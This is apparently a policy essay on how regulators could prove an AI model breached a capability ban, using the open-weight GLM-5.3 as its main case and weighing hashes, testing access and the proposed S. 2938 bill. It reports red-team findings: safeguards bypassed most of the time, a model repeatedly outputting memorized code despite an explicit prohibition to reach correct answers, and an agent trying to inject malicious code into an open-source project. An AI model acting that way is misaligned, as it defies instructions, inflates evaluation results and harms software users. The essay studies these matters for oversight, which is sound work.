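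Irregular ran GLM-5.3's official weights through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once each, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on October 30. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

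None of these testers needed Z.ai's agreement. The license also allows users to fine-tune the model, as the technology outlet IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) explains, so a worst-case test wouldn't violate it.

Z.ai can't withdraw the evidence either. Hugging Face's page for the model shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. Many of those are probably repeat downloads by automated systems, but plenty of people outside Z.ai's control must have a copy. A company that hosts a closed model can replace it overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, after which nobody outside the company can rerun a test on the old version.

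Testers in different countries can also confirm that they are using the same files. The common cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Suppose an American laboratory reports that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold, and Z.ai replies that the laboratory doctored the weights. A Swiss laboratory can download the model separately, check that its hash matches the American one, and repeat the test.

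A matching hash doesn't prove who made a file. If the developer deletes its page and denies having published the model, the accuser needs witnesses, so several independent parties should record the hash while the official page is still up. The second laboratory also needs to know the tester's prompts, tools and training methods, which the hash doesn't show.

A low score from a compressed copy of a model may only reflect damage from the compression. Hugging Face lists 37 versions of GLM-5.3 whose makers have rounded the weights to save memory, and each has its own hash. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for running the model, enough for only about 2.3 bits per weight, compared with 8 or 16 for most of the original weights. Rounding is unlikely to add a banned capability, so a high score from such a copy is good evidence that the original has it too.

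Repeating a fine-tuning test costs more. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face lists 753 billion weights. The 320 billion figure in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore looks wrong, and retraining GLM-5.3 is no cheaper than retraining its predecessor. At 16 bytes per weight, retraining would take about 86 H200 processors, which would cost roughly $43,000 for a week at $3 an hour each. Most governments could afford that, but many universities couldn't.

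### Other ways to expose a closed model

Buying access to a closed, hosted model may be enough to prove a breach, because one success proves that the model has the banned ability. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network while Moonshot still had the only copy of the weights. A tester needs the weights mainly when the model refuses, a filter blocks the request, or the model performs below its real ability.

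A closed model's actions can also be evidence of a breach. MacCarthy describes an AISI test in which an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to inject malicious code into an open-source project. Investigators could examine what the agent submitted without seeing the model's weights.

Sometimes the developer volunteers the information. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it announced that it would treat the model as High in biology, the level that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI couldn't rule the capability out, but a capability ban would normally require proof that the model had it.

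Companies might also stop making declarations like this if doing so could lead to prosecution. Under OpenAI's policy, a High rating requires stronger safeguards, but the company could still sell the product. Z.ai writes in its card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and lists scores that would interest customers. If the same facts could send its staff to prison, a company would have a strong reason to keep quiet. This is an inference about incentives, since nobody has yet enforced such a ban. A law could require declarations and punish false ones, but the government would still need some way to check them.

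Developers can also give testers access by agreement. CAISI has tested closed models with their system-level safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do. But the developer can set conditions and decline the next request.

A law could remove that choice. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing program in the US Department of Energy. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers to hand over a model's weights, code, training data and details of how they trained it on request. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

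This is more than the public gets from an open-weight release. A government tester with the training data could check whether it contained the test questions, or whether the developer really had filtered out hazardous material. The duties could also apply before a model is on sale, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. A developer that didn't comply would be barred from deploying the model, including by publishing its weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

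Under S. 2938, a developer that cooperates could deploy its model whatever the score and without waiting for the results, so the bill isn't a capability ban. It contains no approval step, although Biometric Update refers to "pre-market approvals". The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Its powers to demand material would still suit a capability ban, and would let an American regulator learn at least as much about a closed American model as about an open one.

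Other countries would gain much less, because the program would offer classified testing and a foreign government would have to trust Washington's account of the result. The table compares the routes by who has to cooperate and who can check the evidence. The named examples come from published accounts, but the last two columns are inferences.

| Route to proof | Example | Whose cooperation the accuser needs | Who could repeat the test |
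|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | GLM-5.3 | Nobody's | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Paid access to a hosted model | Kimi K3 before its weights were public | The developer's, to keep the account open | Other customers, until the developer changes the model |
| Developer's declaration | ChatGPT Agent | The developer's | Nobody without the developer's evidence |
| Access by agreement | CAISI's tests of closed models | The developer's | Testers the developer admits |
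| Access required by law | S. 2938, if Congress passed it | The home government's | Testers that government admits |

A secret state program could avoid every one of these routes. For example, a government could train a hacking model for its own intelligence service, sell no access to it, declare nothing, admit no inspectors and decline to enforce its laws against itself. Other countries would have to rely on spies, defectors or a stolen copy of the weights. Even a stolen copy would be weak evidence in public, because there would be no official file to compare its hash with, and the government could call it a forgery.

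The main advantage of open weights in proving a breach is that the accuser can convince people who don't trust it. A regulator that only has to satisfy itself or its own courts can also prove a breach by a closed model if it can compel the developer to hand over the weights.

### Secret tests and dangerous proofs

Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 adds to the case for secret test questions. The company planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts were reviewed. In some runs this code provided an early clue, and in others it supported a finding the model had already made.

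A model that has memorized the original code can look for what the testers changed. That shortcut wouldn't work on a flaw that had been in the software from the start, so some of these successes probably overstate what GLM-5.3 could do in a real attack. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the model has already memorized the code. Telling the model not to use the code doesn't prevent it either. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from outputting memorized code, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers.

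But if the government keeps the test secret, the accused developer can't check whether the grading was correct or whether the questions measured the banned skill. S. 2938 would give developers a formal report on the risks found and would arrange independent assessments "to the extent feasible", but it doesn't promise to show them the questions.

Hashes also offer a partial solution here. A regulator could write 200 tasks and publish a hash of the file containing them before the developer releases its model. If it later found a breach, it would show the file to a neutral panel, which could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the tasks to suit the accusation. The panel could then give the developer 50 of the tasks and keep the rest for future tests. With an open model, the panel could also rerun the test. This scheme is inferred from how hashes work, and S. 2938 contains nothing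 like it.

Some proofs are too dangerous to publish. To prove that a model can help with a biological weapon after fine-tuning, a tester would have to show the training data, the modified weights or the answers, and any of these could help an attacker. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private for this reason.

The problem is easier to manage in hacking, because an exploit is much less dangerous once users have patched the flaw. Z.ai launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside GLM-5.3, according to eWeek. An accuser could also publish what the model had done, once the flaws were patched.

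Evidence of a biological capability can't be made safe to publish by releasing a patch, so the accuser's best option is probably to give its training data and test to inspectors from a country that both sides accept. The inspectors would download the official weights, check the hash, repeat the fine-tuning and publish only the score. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, and a few more people would have seen hazardous material. For a closed model, the developer would also have to give the inspectors access.

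### Accusations from rivals

An accuser may want the model to fail the test. A rival state could train an open model intensively on hacking and then claim the model had the ability all along. A commercial rival has similar motives, which is a reason to read Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3 with some care.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models". This comparison favors Anthropic's business. If Claude's safeguards included filters outside the weights, no open release could have matched them.

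The broader conclusion that GLM-5.3 is very good at building exploits doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, because CAISI, Irregular, the Japanese institute and Z.ai all reported strong results too. Irregular tested the official weights, so nobody can suspect that it taught the model to hack. An accuser with a choice should therefore present results from the unmodified model first, and fine-tune only if those fall short of the threshold.

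If a tester has to fine-tune a model to reveal a banned capability, other laboratories can repeat the fine-tuning. They can also give a permitted model the same training, which helps separate what the tested model could already do from what the tester taught it. A rival's claim of a breach deserves little trust if the rival won't let anyone repeat its training. These safeguards against a biased tester work better for open models because the developer's critics and defenders can start from identical weights.

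They don't settle how much training is fair. According to the *GLM-5.3* card, "every gain comes from post-training", meaning further training of the same base model that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, another exploit-building benchmark, the number of tasks solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130, out of 869.

If a rival government had taken GLM-5.2 in June, trained it to score 54% on ExploitBench and accused Z.ai of releasing a model with that capability, Z.ai would have objected that the government had taught it the skill. Two months later, Z.ai announced a model with that score after further training of its own. The card doesn't give the cost of that training, so a regulator couldn't tell from it whether the training fell within the modification budget. With a generous budget, GLM-5.2 may already have been in breach of a 50%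 threshold in June, although CAISI had measured it at 21.4%.

### Responsibility for modified versions

If a stranger fine-tunes an open model past the threshold, the stranger or the original developer could be responsible. Tse and colleagues treat this as an open question. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3.

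S. 2938 would put duties on both the company that designed a covered model and anyone who "substantially modifies" it, since it counts both as developers. The bill doesn't define "substantially", so it's unclear whether that includes a hobbyist who spends $200 removing a model's refusals.

Licenses do little to settle the question. According to IT之家, Z.ai requires a safety review only from organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service to others. Even strict terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the license prohibited it. Tse and colleagues add that license restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy.

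A capability ban with a clear modification budget could divide responsibility fairly clearly. The imaginary model Heron broke into 7 of 20 networks with its refusals removed and 12 after a week of fine-tuning, and the ban's threshold is 10. If the budget includes the fine-tuning, Heron's developer breached the ban by publishing the original weights. If the budget covers only the removal of refusals, the developer complied, and whoever fine-tuned Heron created the banned model. Both could be liable if Heron had already been over the threshold and the second person published a stronger version. This division is an inference, but it fits a ban on capabilities better than one on uses, because it depends on what was in each set of published weights.

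Proving a breach also requires investigators to work out where a modified model came from. A hash can't help, since any modification changes it. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and watermarks in the weights that survive some modification, but a determined person can defeat both. The number of variants adds to the difficulty. Casper and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that violate their policies, and that fine-tuning each suspect model to see what it can do would take a lot of computing power.

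Regulators would probably focus on the original developer, which has a known address and money to pay fines. An anonymous account that uploads an uncensored copy would be harder to trace.

### Proof that comes after release

Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders their best evidence, but the developer can then no longer recall the model. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after release. Its GLM-5.3 assessment appeared 20 days after release, and the Japanese one after 63. This is fast for serious testing, but it left plenty of time for anyone to download the weights.

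MacCarthy thinks a ban could still work after release. Most people get weights from Hugging Face or run models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all these companies. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that "bad actors abroad would simply download them", and compares it to the argument that gun control disarms only the law-abiding. He thinks driving a dangerous model underground is worthwhile even if some criminals keep it.

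He is probably right about casual misuse, especially of a model as large as GLM-5.3, which few people can run at home. The attackers governments worry about most are the least likely to be affected, since they could have saved a copy in the first week and own or rent servers abroad. A ban would also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping.

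Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, so some of the testing happened before the weights were public. It announced the model on August 14, with added safeguards to reject malicious requests, but at first let only selected security partners test it. According to IT之家, Z.ai said that because of the model's hacking ability, it spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation before publishing the weights.

During those two weeks GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model, and outsiders could test it only on Z.ai's terms. The delay seems to have done little to strengthen the safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them most of the time and the model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. Z.ai's model card gives capability scores but no results from fine-tuning attacks, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone ran a worst-case test before Z.ai released the weights.

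Staged release is also voluntary. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, and observed that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A ban could instead make developers deposit the weights with a testing body and wait for a result before publishing. S. 2938 would forbid open release by a developer that won't hand over its weights, but it lacks the waiting period. A deposit rule would apply the testing route designed for closed models to open ones. Testing would be less independent, because only the testing body would have the weights before release, when a bad result could still prevent it.

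### Equal rules and unequal evidence

Suppose ten open models and ten closed ones are available, and three of each are over the threshold. If regulators can prove 90% of the breaches by open models but only 30% of those by closed ones, they will make an average of 2.7 findings against open models and 0.9 against closed ones. Open models would account for half the breaches and three-quarters of the findings. (The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

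This looks worse when closed models reach a banned capability first. On the hacking index that Barry describes, GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The first developer found in breach could therefore be one that published its weights, even though closed competitors had passed the same limit half a year before.

Open models are at less of a disadvantage when closed models are on sale and perform at full ability when tested. Z.ai's model card lists ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, 78.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the threshold were 50%, the published scores alone would be evidence against all three companies. Open models are at the greatest disadvantage compared with secret state programs and models that companies use only internally, because outsiders can't test either.

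Tse and colleagues argue for treating open models more strictly because their safeguards don't last and nobody can monitor their users. This is a strong argument about when to publish weights, but a weaker one about a capability ban, because safeguards don't count under such a ban for closed models either. A lower threshold and better evidence would each make open developers easier to convict, and a legislature that wanted both effects should have to justify the lower threshold separately.

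MacCarthy would apply the same safety requirements to open and closed models and make compliance a condition of access to the US market. He thinks this would give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China. But China's best-known models are mostly open and America's best are mostly closed. Even with equal rules, an agreement enforced by testing published weights would therefore give American testers much more evidence about Chinese companies than China would get about American ones. China would probably want something comparable, such as neutral inspectors running white-box tests on American companies' own servers, though this is an inference.

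Giving regulators more access to closed models seems a better remedy than ignoring good evidence about open ones. Without that access, a developer whose model was close to the threshold could avoid most outside testing by keeping the weights private. The developer's filters and account bans might prevent some misuse, but the regulator would know less about what the model could do.
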